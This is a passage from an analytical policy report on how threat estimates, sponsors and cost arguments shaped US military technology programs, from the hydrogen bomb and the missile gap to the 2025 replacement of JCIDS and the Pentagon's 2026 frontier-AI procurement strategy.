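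The nuclear-powered aircraft had both technical problems and strong rivals, so it is hard to tell which did more to end it. The B-70 is better evidence that a rival matters, because Kennedy's main objection was that missiles could do its job for less. But a rival does not guarantee a quick decision. The nuclear aircraft program lasted 15 years, with support from the Air Force and Congress, even though the Air Force's ballistic missile program began at about the same time.

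### Who waits longest?

Technologies without a sponsor within a military service seem to face the worst delays. The Army adapted the Stryker from a vehicle already in production, which makes it a useful comparison with the mine-resistant vehicles. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, wanted a lighter armored force after a slow deployment to Kosovo in 1999. The Army chose the vehicle in November 2000 and had the first units ready by 2003. Shinseki intervened personally to keep the program moving, while the mine-resistant vehicles had no comparable supporter until Gates.

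Lack of funding can delay a system even after its requirement is approved, as happened with the MC-12W surveillance aircraft. US Special Operations Command asked for more airborne surveillance in November 2006, and the Joint Staff validated the need in January 2007. More than a year later, the request was still unfunded. Gates set up a task force in April 2008, and the Air Force fitted existing sensors to the commercial King Air aircraft. The first aircraft reached the war zone less than eight months after the money became available, and the Air Force flew the first combat mission in June 2009.

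This evidence has a selection problem. Van Atta and colleagues studied accelerated programs, which somebody eventually pushed forward, so their cases would not include a technology that never found a powerful supporter. Having no sponsor therefore probably hurts a technology's chances more than these cases suggest.

### How closely does frontier AI resemble these cases?

The government was effectively the only customer for the nuclear-powered aircraft and the B-70, so canceling them stopped their development as weapons. AI companies have civilian customers, so a cancellation would limit military use, but the companies would keep improving their models. The military could change its mind a year later and get a better model. The bombers are a closer match for models or computing centers built only for the military, which would depend much more on a single customer.

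The B-70 bomber had to compete with missiles. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model is competition from a cheaper model that is good enough. But missiles could take over the bomber's main mission, whereas a cheaper model would replace a frontier model only for some tasks. The cost test is therefore unlikely to lead to one decisive cancellation.

As with frontier AI, people had to use the Predator to find out what they needed it for. AI trials should be even easier to arrange because the models already exist, but their results may be less obvious. A commander could see at once what a drone's camera showed, while an office may need months to learn whether a better model improves its work.

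The MC-12W and the mine-resistant vehicles are probably the closest matches to frontier AI, since the Pentagon was mostly adapting things it could already buy. Private development spares the military years of engineering, but officials still have to find money and a sponsor. That should be easier for a small AI subscription than for a fleet of aircraft. But soldiers were dying for lack of armored vehicles, which eventually forced leaders to act, and there are few uses of AI where delay does such obvious harm.

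## When have threat estimates sped up a new technology?

The Pentagon took years to buy vehicles that could survive the roadside bombs in Iraq, even though the danger was obvious. In other cases, the United States moved quickly and spent heavily because of threats that were much less certain and sometimes turned out not to exist.

### The German bomb

In late 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms can split. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first received $6,000 for research.

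The alarm alone therefore achieved very little. The government committed fully only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. In 1942 the Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project, now a popular model for proposed government AI programs. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. Its head, General Leslie Groves, paid for several ways of producing bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. The administration hid the spending from almost everyone in Congress, and no office had to show that the bomb was worth the cost.

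In 1942, Germany gave up on building an atomic bomb during the war. US officials had no good evidence of this until November 1944, when an intelligence team found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the US bomb project soon afterwards because the German threat had gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

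The United States was still fighting Japan, and the committee overseeing the atomic bomb project had discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target as early as May 1943. Some officials also expected the bomb to strengthen their position against the Soviet Union. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that a failure would bring relentless investigation. The war with Japan is probably enough to explain why nobody stopped the work, but stopping would have been hard even without that war.

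### The hydrogen bomb

The New York Review of Books recounts that on September 23, 1949, President Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. The CIA had thought 1953 was the most likely date for such an explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission began reviewing its whole program, including a proposed hydrogen bomb known as the Super. It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion larger, with no known limit.

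The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present opposed it. They thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that nobody could be sure a design would work without building and exploding it. Their main objection was moral, because a bomb that destroyed hundreds of square miles would inevitably kill huge numbers of civilians. Six members wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it.

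The committee also applied something close to the threat and cost tests. It could not tell whether the Super would cost more or less than existing bombs per square mile of damage. The majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would produce one within a decade. If it did, they believed, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super. The same report asked for more effort on battlefield atomic weapons and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material, so the members were not trying to save money on nuclear weapons.

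In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) told Truman that three of the five commissioners, himself included, opposed going ahead at that time. The commissioners accepted a more alarming estimate than the committee had. They accepted that the United States would need at least three years to build the bomb and that the Soviet Union could probably build it in about the same time. But they also accepted that the Super might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. Gordon Dean, in the minority, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. He argued that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Henry Smyth, in the majority, thought a decision against the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

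The commissioners agreed on what the Soviet Union could do but disagreed about whether the Super was a useful response, so a better estimate would not have settled the argument.

Truman appointed Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. According to an account published by Oxford University Press, Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' recommendation to Truman, bypassing the other two. When the three men met Truman on January 31, 1950, he had already made up his mind, and the meeting lasted seven minutes. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment," but seems to have had little doubt about the decision.

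In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said only that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He left the scale and pace of that work to the Commission and the Pentagon, according to Foster's later Pentagon memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. In March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

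On the day he announced the hydrogen bomb program, Truman also ordered a review of US objectives in light of the atomic bombs the Soviet Union probably had and the hydrogen bombs it might get. *NSC 68*, the resulting National Security Council report, quotes the proposal for this review, including the question of whether a program to find out if the hydrogen bomb was feasible would prejudge more fundamental decisions. Truman started the program before the review was complete.

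The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some thermonuclear fuel in August 1953 and a more advanced design in November 1955, well within the decade. The committee had been too relaxed about the Soviet program, but *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article by Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judges that the committee's opposition to the hydrogen bomb was basically correct. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary fission bomb more than 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which supports the committee's point about retaliation.

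### The missile gap

The rocket that launched Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union could build a missile able to reach the United States, but not how many it would build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. US analysts had few ways to check, so they relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet industry could produce.

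| Date of US estimate | Soviet long-range missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 within two or three years of the first deployment |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", the claim that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. In February 1961 McNamara told reporters privately that he had found no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In September, photographs from new reconnaissance satellites led analysts to cut their estimate of the Soviet force. The new estimate was probably still too high, since later accounts put the number of operational Soviet launchers at about four. The United States already had dozens of long-range missiles on land and several submarines that each carried 16 shorter-range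 missiles.

By the time of the lower estimate, the government had already committed much of the extra money. Eisenhower doubted the missile gap but had still sped up missile programs after Sputnik. In his March 1961 budget message, Kennedy had cut the B-70 bomber, added ten Polaris submarines to the plan, and funded more capacity to produce Minuteman, a new land-based missile. The lower estimate did not reverse these increases, and the United States eventually fielded 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines. It may have helped McNamara refuse the much larger force that the Air Force wanted. In a September 1967 speech, he said the country would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

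### A threat to fit the system

McNamara spent much of that speech arguing against missile defense. He said that a large system to stop a Soviet attack might cost $40 billion, and that the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to overwhelm it. He then announced a smaller system, costing about $5 billion, to defend against China.

China had tested its first hydrogen bomb that June but had no missile that could reach the United States. McNamara called the grounds for the smaller system "marginal." The Joint Chiefs and powerful members of Congress were pressing him for a missile defense, and President Johnson did not want Republicans to accuse him during the 1968 election of neglecting one. China was a convenient enemy because a light defense could plausibly stop a few simple missiles but clearly could not stop the Soviet force.

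In 1969 President Nixon kept the interceptors and radars that McNamara had justified as a defense against China, but he renamed the program and made its main job protecting US missile silos from a Soviet attack. China did not test a missile with the range to reach the continental United States until 1980. The hardware stayed the same when its justification changed, which suggests that support for the system came before the threat used to justify it.

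### Strategic Computing

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a government program to build computers for artificial intelligence. Two years later the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. By 1993 DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on the initiative, trying to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Roland and Shiman (2002) tell its history in *Strategic Computing*. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its support, and the historians never got complete access to the agency's records.

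Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that microchips, computer design and AI software were all ready for major advances, and that tight budgets in the 1970s had held researchers back. His first proposal for this work, in September 1982, asked for about $650 million to $730 million over six years and cited competition with Japan to justify the amount. But neither Kahn nor DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was very worried about Japan. They had visited and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and pursuing the wrong technical approach. Cooper used the argument anyway, and later said, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."

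The Japanese threat was especially persuasive in Congress. *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, warned that Japan was about to dominate AI. Feigenbaum, whose research DARPA had long funded, repeated the warning to a House committee. A senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to Japan, and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper wanted for the first year.

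Japan was a commercial rival but a military ally, so it was an odd threat to use to justify a defense program. In his May 1983 draft, Kahn replaced Japan with the Soviet Union, although he still described the program as "a fifth generation activity."

Cooper also insisted on military applications, because he doubted that generals or politicians would pay for computer science. *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists one for each service: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. In the final plan, these applications determined what the computers had to do. The Army's vehicle was supposed to scout across 50 kilometers of country at up to 60 kilometers an hour. The planners calculated that its software would have to apply about 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems managed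 50 to 100.

DARPA had chosen the applications largely to sell research that Kahn already wanted to do, though they looked like requirements. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, endorsed them in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the program. Two of the reviewers had doubts. One, Robert Everett, thought the military needed a better understanding of its own problems more than it needed extra computing power.

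Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence. DARPA canceled the Army's vehicle and the pilot's associate, but the Navy received two useful planning systems, and the work on speech recognition met or exceeded its goals. DART, software for planning military transport, was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War that some people thought it justified everything the program had spent on AI. DARPA also helped make massively parallel computers practical. These machines divide a problem among many processors and became the basis of a new high-performance computing program. Strategic Computing ended quietly on June 30, 1993. Roland and Shiman blame its failures largely on software that lagged behind the hardware and on frequent changes of management.

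The $1 billion came on top of DARPA's existing computing budget, so the sales pitch brought in new money. How much of that money was due to concern about Japan is harder to say, since the Reagan administration was already increasing defense spending. The US lead in AI and software grew over the decade, but even some of the program's supporters noted that Japan had taken the wrong approach from the start.

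### Military aims in research calls

DARPA and other Pentagon agencies still present AI research as the solution to military problems. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 Pentagon documents from 2007 to 2023 inviting researchers to apply for funding. They used software to search and sort them, then closely read a selection, including DARPA calls that mentioned AI.

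Military aims appeared even in calls for basic research, which is officially done without a specific application in mind. A fellowship for "blue sky" research required a connection to long-term national security needs. In a call for research on laser sensing, the Army suggested that the results could help aim artillery.

Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring "one small problem" caveat, in which officials praise a technique and then name a weakness that more research should fix. In a 2021 funding call, for instance, officials praised the success of reinforcement learning (training software by trial and error) at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on problems of practical interest. Partial success then becomes a reason for more funding. This argument rests on the gap between what the technology can do and what the military wants it to do, so it does not need a foreign enemy.

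Some calls for research mention rivals. In 2019 a DARPA office asked for technologies that would make US forces more lethal "in an era of eroding dominance." Widder and colleagues object that the United States outspent the next ten countries combined in 2023, but a country can outspend its rivals and still lose a technological lead. According to a 2020 call for social science research, "the world finds itself in a race" to develop and deploy AI, whether or not AI brings power.

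Officials' enthusiasm also followed civilian research. In 2017 and 2018, some funding calls dismissed deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, for its "crippling fragility," and several ruled it out. A few years later, calls treated AI as inevitable, although Widder and colleagues found no clear public record of military success that would explain the change.

The study is an interpretation by researchers critical of military funding. It does not measure how often these patterns occur, and it covers what agencies asked for, not the contracts they awarded. It therefore cannot show how much money a claimed threat added.

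### Why high estimates tend to win

An estimate is easiest to inflate when nobody can check it. Before reconnaissance satellites, analysts could defend a wide range of figures for Soviet missiles, and their employers had a stake in the answer. In 1961 the Air Force, which operated the US land-based missiles, gave the highest figures for the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The Air Force may have believed its figures, since officers who have built their careers around missiles may expect an enemy to want a lot of them.

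Underestimating a threat can also do much more harm than overestimating it. By the expected-loss rule, hurrying a program is worthwhile if its cost, *C*, is less than *p × D*, where *p* is the chance that a rival would otherwise get there first and *D* is the damage that hurrying would then avert. For example, a hypothetical program that costs $2 billion and would avert $200 billion in damage breaks even at a 1 percent chance. Analysts can rarely rule out a 1 percent chance, so a lower estimate may not change the decision. Officials also have personal reasons to overestimate threats, since they may be blamed for a disaster if they underestimate one, while few people will miss the money wasted if they overestimate it.

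This reasoning is easy to misuse because *D* includes only the damage that hurrying would prevent. The General Advisory Committee's point about retaliation implied that *D* was small. If atomic bombs could deter the Soviet Union just as well, even a near-certain Soviet hydrogen bomb was a weak reason to hurry. *C* can also be much larger than the budget. Lilienthal and the other commissioners warned that the arms race would intensify if both countries pursued the Super. If a rival speeds up in response, *p* also increases.

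Lower estimates had less effect than higher ones in these cases. The Manhattan Project continued even though Germany had no bomb, and the US missile force kept growing after the lower estimate of September 1961. But these are all programs that went ahead. A scare that officials investigated and dismissed would not have led to a famous program, so it would be missing from these cases.

### Were the fears reasonable?

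Some overestimates of foreign threats were reasonable at the time. In 1941 Germany had uranium, excellent physicists and a head start, and nobody in Washington could know that it would give up on the bomb. Wrongly dismissing the threat would have had terrible consequences. Analysts also underestimated some threats, including the first Soviet atomic bomb.

The fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was reasonable too. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the Soviet Union would have built the bomb regardless. The United States could still have chosen to rely on its atomic bombs.

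The missile gap is harder to judge. A large Soviet missile force was possible in 1957, and Khrushchev encouraged people to believe in it. But American spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding one, which gave Eisenhower some reason for his doubts.

This defense does not work for Strategic Computing, because Congress approved the program partly on the basis of a threat that its sponsors, Kahn and Cooper, cited but did not believe in. The research may still have been worth paying for.

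Analysts were eventually able to correct the missile estimates with satellite photographs because launch sites are large and hard to hide. Estimates of China's AI are harder to check this way, since a satellite can photograph a data center but not the model running inside it.

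## What replaced the US joint requirements system in 2025?

The Pentagon abolished JCIDS mainly because its leaders thought the system was too slow. Critics usually said approval took 800 days. A speaker at a September 2025 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) called this the average time the JROC took to approve the need for a weapon, but Defense One (2025) reported that GAO had found approval could take up to 800 days.

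GAO's evidence for the figure of about 800 days was much weaker than that. *Weapon System Requirements* (GAO, 2021) reviewed 12 capability development documents from the three military departments, but the figure came from one Army program. The Army had withdrawn that program from JCIDS to use a faster route, so it should have had no approval date. In the Joint Staff's faulty database, opening an approved document could change its approval date to that day. For another program, the database showed a review more than nine times as long as the sponsor's records did.

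The auditors therefore could not calculate a reliable average. They confirmed that none of the documents completed the process within the 103 days suggested in Joint Staff guidance, a target that also lacked supporting data.

*Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS)*, by Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues (2022), offers better evidence of a long delay. They worked for the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (AIRC), which the Pentagon had asked to model the process. Using records for 20 Navy documents submitted between 2016 and 2021, they estimated that a sponsor needed an average of 852 days to prepare and get approval for two documents in succession, one describing the capability gap and the next describing the proposed system. But the records came from the same database that GAO had found unreliable. Because the documents were classified, the researchers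 also could not tell whether more complicated ones took longer.

AIRC (2024) later put the average review of a single capability development document at 336 days, based on the Navy sample. US Special Operations Command approved its own full documents in an average of 157 days and a shorter type in 85, but these averages cover only five and 15 documents, respectively. Probably, one major document takes about a year and both take more than two, but this is a guess because nobody has measured the times well.

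Some of that time was not the Joint Staff's fault. The Air Force and Navy held their own reviews during the joint review, and sponsors managed the slowest stage, in which they answered comments from other offices. Sponsors told GAO that the comments improved their documents.

### The August 2025 memo

On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS in a memo. The details below come from a version dated November 7, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Hegseth and Feinberg made four main changes.

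First, they told the JROC to stop approving the services' own requirements, as far as the law allows, and instead to rank the military's "Key Operational Problems" every year. These are things the joint force cannot yet do, and they are supposed to follow from the National Defense Strategy and from plans for how the services will fight together.

Second, they created the Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board to connect the ranking to the budget. The Deputy Secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it. In each budget cycle, the board considers some of the highest-ranked problems and any topics the co-chairs nominate. It can recommend starting, changing or ending programs.

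Third, they set up a Joint Acceleration Reserve, beginning with the fiscal 2027 budget, to help projects cross the "valley of death" between a successful prototype and a funded program. The Pentagon's cost office holds back part of the money that the services would otherwise plan to spend, and the board recommends which projects should get it. The memo does not set an amount. The reserve is a share of a planned budget, so Congress still has to appropriate the money.

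Fourth, they created the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, an office that studies the top problems, describes them to companies and organizes experiments with possible solutions. It can then recommend funding the successful solutions from the reserve. The Pentagon developed the Predator drone in a similar way.

The first change was smaller than it sounds because the JROC had already narrowed its focus in November 2018. Until then, it approved requirements for all the most expensive programs. Afterward, it concentrated on programs with a "joint performance requirement," such as a need that more than one service shared or a system that had to exchange data on joint networks. The services approved the other documents themselves. A Joint Staff official decided which documents had a joint performance requirement and could overrule the service. The memo makes it harder to keep a document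 at the joint level by requiring the vice chairman to sign a statement of the legal reason. The Joint Staff then has 15 days to settle the matter, with a single round of comments.

The link between requirements and money is a bigger change. Under JCIDS, the JROC approved needs without funding them, so it could approve almost all of them. The new board has to choose among projects if the reserve is too small to pay for them all.

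Most former officials who spoke to Breaking Defense welcomed the memo, but a senior service official worried about losing a useful check. The official cited the Army's rush to buy drones. If the Army chose small drones for the Pacific, they might lack the range commanders there need, and the JROC was supposed to catch such mistakes.

### The Joint Force Requirements Process

The successor, the Joint Force Requirements Process, took effect on January 15, 2026. Bertuca (2026) reported two weeks later in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the Pentagon had formally put it in place. The Military Health System's slides, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, explain how it works.

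The new rules use slightly different terms from the memo. The JROC now ranks "Joint Operational Problems," and it uses the key problems from the National Defense Strategy to help decide what belongs on the list. A joint operational problem is a challenge that keeps the force from achieving an objective "based on doctrine, threat, or concept."

The JROC also kept more of its oversight role than the memo suggested. Hegseth and Feinberg had told the Joint Staff to send most service documents back without acting on them. Under the January rules, services approve their own requirements and then submit them to the Joint Staff's database, which GAO found unreliable. The JROC can pull a program out for review. Reviewers check whether the equipment works with other services' equipment, duplicates something, and helps with a ranked problem. The slides call this "review, not validation," but the difference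 may be small for a service whose program has been pulled.

Some joint review is worth keeping. Mansouri and colleagues describe the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, when Army and Marine units in the same city struggled to communicate because the Army used radios while the Marines mostly used internet chat. Each system may have met its own service's needs, and the problem appeared only when the two forces had to work together.

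Another change lets a combatant command, which directs forces in a region or for a particular function, write a requirement without a service sponsor if the risk of leaving a gap is unacceptable. This could help technologies that no service wants to sponsor. It would have done little for the mine-resistant vehicles without funding, since commanders had already asked for them.

The JROC is supposed to replace consensus with "productively adversarial" debate. That may be difficult while the services still supply most of its members, because they can trade support over rankings as critics said they did over approvals.

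### Has the new system worked?

There is little public evidence either way. The Pentagon issued the new rules quickly, but it does not appear to have published a ranked list of problems. The full list may well be secret, since the memo tells the new engineering office to give companies only "a suitable version" of each problem.

Electronic warfare is likely to be on the list of key operational problems. DefenseScoop reported that General Christopher Mahoney, then the nominee for vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators in September 2025 that it would be one of the problems the JROC pursued. He made that promise before the new process existed, so it does not show where the problem ranked or whether it received any money.

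It is also unclear how much money the reserve has received. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, so the reserve could not have paid for anything during the first year after the memo. Officially, success means that the department routinely solves its hardest problems within one budget cycle, and it is too early to judge by that standard.

There seems to be no public list of ranked problems that includes AI. Even a complete list might not show whether AI is a priority, because AI is usually a possible solution rather than a problem. A model could help analysts find targets, protect networks or plan supplies, so proposals for many ranked problems could include AI even if it isn't listed itself. The two chairs of the budget board can also nominate AI directly, whatever its rank. The Pentagon set its priorities for AI in a separate strategy in January 2026.

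### What remains of the threat and cost tests?

Abolishing JCIDS removed one place where officials applied the tests, but most of the others remain. The JROC still has duties under Section 181 of Title 10, the federal law that establishes it, and the memo directs the Joint Staff to keep doing whatever the law expressly requires. The services still have to decide what they need. Hegseth and Feinberg told them to review their own procedures and remove steps that add little value, so these checks may weaken or vary more between services.

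The memo orders officials to remove references to JCIDS from the acquisition rules. It does not abolish analyses of alternatives, milestone reviews or the intelligence rules for major programs.

The cost office has probably gained influence. Under JCIDS it was one of several offices that commented on requirements documents. Now it proposes the size of the reserve, maintains it and helps prepare the board's recommendations. The cost test for projects funded from the reserve may therefore be stricter than before, because money given to one project is more clearly unavailable to others. Most military spending will never pass through the reserve, and the effect on that spending depends on how carefully each service checks its own plans.

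The services may also become more flexible about performance targets. The memo calls for them to let program managers trade performance for speed or lower cost, and to use recent technology. A manager who wrote a requirement around one AI model could then switch to a better or cheaper one without new approval. This would weaken the argument that requirements cap demand for frontier AI, which depends on approved performance levels being hard to change.

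### Is a ranked problem just a threat under another name?

A joint operational problem will often be a specific threat, but it does not have to be. It could be shooting down a particular Chinese missile, or it could be a task that several enemies might make necessary, such as communicating while radios are being jammed. Because the definition includes doctrine and operating concepts as well as threats, a problem could also come from the way the US military wants to fight, even if no enemy has a new capability.

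This is quite close to capabilities-based planning, except that it ranks problems by severity. When there is not enough money to address every problem, ranking them is more useful than checking whether each gap is real, as JCIDS did. Intelligence about adversaries should affect the ranking, since jamming is a more serious problem if a likely enemy is good at it.

Ranking problems does not establish how much capability is enough. A problem such as "make decisions faster than the enemy" could stay near the top of the list indefinitely, with each better AI model a plausible answer, because the need is relative to the enemy and has no fixed ceiling. The new process could therefore increase demand for frontier AI if leaders choose broad problems like this one, but would increase it less if they choose narrow ones with a clear test of success.

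### The routes around JCIDS

Many programs had ways to avoid the full process well before 2025. The table uses the January 2026 timelines for urgent and emergent needs.

| Route | When a military can use it | What it avoids | Intended speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent need | A current conflict, with lives or a mission at risk | Some of the normal reviews | Approval in 15 days, first use within a year |
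| Emergent need | An expected conflict with similar risks | Some of the normal reviews | Approval in 45 days, first use within two years |
| Middle-tier acquisition | Technology mature enough to prototype or field quickly | Most traditional requirements and acquisition rules | Five years at most |
| Software Acquisition Pathway | Custom software and software inside weapons | The full JCIDS process | A usable version within a year of first funding |
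| Other transaction agreement | Research, prototypes and some later production | Most federal contracting rules | No general deadline |

The JROC separated the urgent and emergent routes in January 2012, according to GAO. Both routes still depend heavily on a threat, and commanders accept that the equipment may be harder to maintain and that troops may train with it less.

Middle-tier acquisition depends more on the technology than on the threat. The Army program behind the 800-day figure was the best-known example of a slow JCIDS review, but it had left JCIDS for the middle-tier route.

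The Software Acquisition Pathway, which the Pentagon established in 2020, is the closest fit for AI because AI's uses become clear only after people try it. A sponsor writes a short statement of needs and then works with users to decide what each new version should do. The program is supposed to deliver regular updates, and users judge whether the software is worth having. In March 2025, five months before he abolished JCIDS, Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for software development.

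Other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts that the Predator program used, make it easier to hire a company that dislikes ordinary government contracts. A successful prototype can also lead to a production agreement without another competition. These agreements don't give an office a reason to buy something or the money to buy it, but the office can combine them with one of the other routes.

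Eric Felt, a former Air Force space acquisition official, told Breaking Defense that the most successful recent programs had all been "JCIDS exempt." That pattern is only suggestive, because the exempt programs were not a random sample. The Pentagon reserves the middle tier for fairly mature technology and the urgent route for needs that leaders already care about, so both kinds of program would have had a better chance of success under any process.

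### How much could JCIDS have delayed AI?

For most purchases of AI software, JCIDS probably caused little or no delay. Before the 2018 change, a $20 million trial of a commercial model would usually have been too small for joint review, which was mainly for programs expected to cost more than about $200 million to develop or $920 million to buy, in 2020 dollars. After the change, a small AI purchase could in principle have needed joint approval if it affected several services or joint networks. But from 2020 a sponsor could usually choose the software pathway instead, or run a prototype under an other transaction agreement.

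The delay could have been much longer for a large system connecting several services, such as software that combines sensor data and helps commanders assign weapons to targets. Such a system might well have had a joint performance requirement. Judging by the Navy figures, a sponsor who took the full route might have waited about a year for the main document and more than two years for both. AI companies could replace their best models several times in that period. A sponsor who wrote the requirement around a task could still buy the latest model at the end, but one who specified a technical design might have to start again or accept something outdated.

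AI inside a new aircraft or missile would also have had to wait for the weapon's own requirement. Blaming JCIDS for delaying the AI in that case makes little sense unless the software could have been useful on an older weapon in the meantime.

These figures are closer to an upper limit on the delay JCIDS caused than to the delay itself. Engineers can keep testing a prototype while officials review a document, and a program that gets early approval may still have to wait for money. The MC-12W surveillance aircraft had to wait for money, so a faster requirements process would have saved it very little time.

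JCIDS may have had a larger, indirect effect on AI that review times would not show. An officer who expected two years of paperwork might not have proposed an ambitious system, or might have split it into small trials that didn't need joint approval.

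## How does the Pentagon justify its current frontier AI programs?

The Pentagon's main statement of what it wants from AI is a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which came from outside the joint requirements process. Hegseth signed it on January 9, 2026, six days before the new process took effect. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counted it as the department's third such strategy in four years. Hegseth used the memo to tell the department what to buy and how to choose, so it serves much of the purpose of a requirement, though it is not formally one.

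### The 30-day rule

Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old." He told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Pentagon's shared AI tools, to arrange with AI companies to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this speed "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

Under Hegseth's rule, the standard is whatever companies have just released, instead of a fixed level of performance or a lead over a rival (*q = r + m*). The requirement on day *t* is roughly

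*q(t) = f(t − 30)*

where *f(t)* is the capability of the best model that the public can use on day *t*. The rival does not appear in this formula. If analysts decided tomorrow that China's AI was much worse than they had thought, the requirement would stay the same. It rises when a company releases a better model, so no level of capability is enough for long.

Hegseth also wanted leading models to reach all three million of the department's civilian and military personnel. That goal largely rules out the cheaper approach of reserving frontier models for people with hard tasks and giving everyone else simpler ones.

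He called military AI a "race" and an "arms race," and referred to adversaries and "the enemy," but did not name a country or a foreign capability. The classified annexes may be more specific.

One possible defense of the rule is that adversaries can often use public models too, so the best public model is a rough minimum for what an enemy might have, and a military that falls behind it is taking a risk. This argument is strong for contests such as cyber operations but weak for tasks such as transcribing maintenance records. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also doubts that having the newest model matters so much, arguing that military advantage depends more on how widely a force adopts a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first.

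The cost test is even weaker in the strategy. Hegseth named a second primary criterion, the model's "objectivity", but not price. He wanted future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions. A measure of mission impact could work as a cost test if somebody compared it with the price. Usage alone is a poor guide, because a tool that is free to its users can be popular without being worth what the department pays.

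Hegseth also gave the military a reason to use AI in exercises whether or not it helped. He told the Pentagon's cost office, which normally questions spending on new technology, to review the funding of military exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems.

Price may matter less if the Pentagon rents its software, because using an older model saves no money when the license includes new ones at no extra charge. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in September that he would pay for a license and "iterate inside of that license period," according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

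### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and send other obstacles to higher officials. Three days after signing the strategy, Hegseth said in a speech that the department would treat barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

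The board can waive only nonstatutory rules, so it cannot appropriate money or remove the JROC's legal duties. It can probably waive much of the Pentagon's own guidance, including many of the rules on describing threats. But Hegseth's list of obstacles covered data, security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring, and did not mention threat reports or requirements documents. He may have thought that abolishing JCIDS had already dealt with those.

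Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that Hegseth had not said what safeguards would replace the waived rules. The department also had few people to supply them. The GAO found that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

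### Memorandum 11

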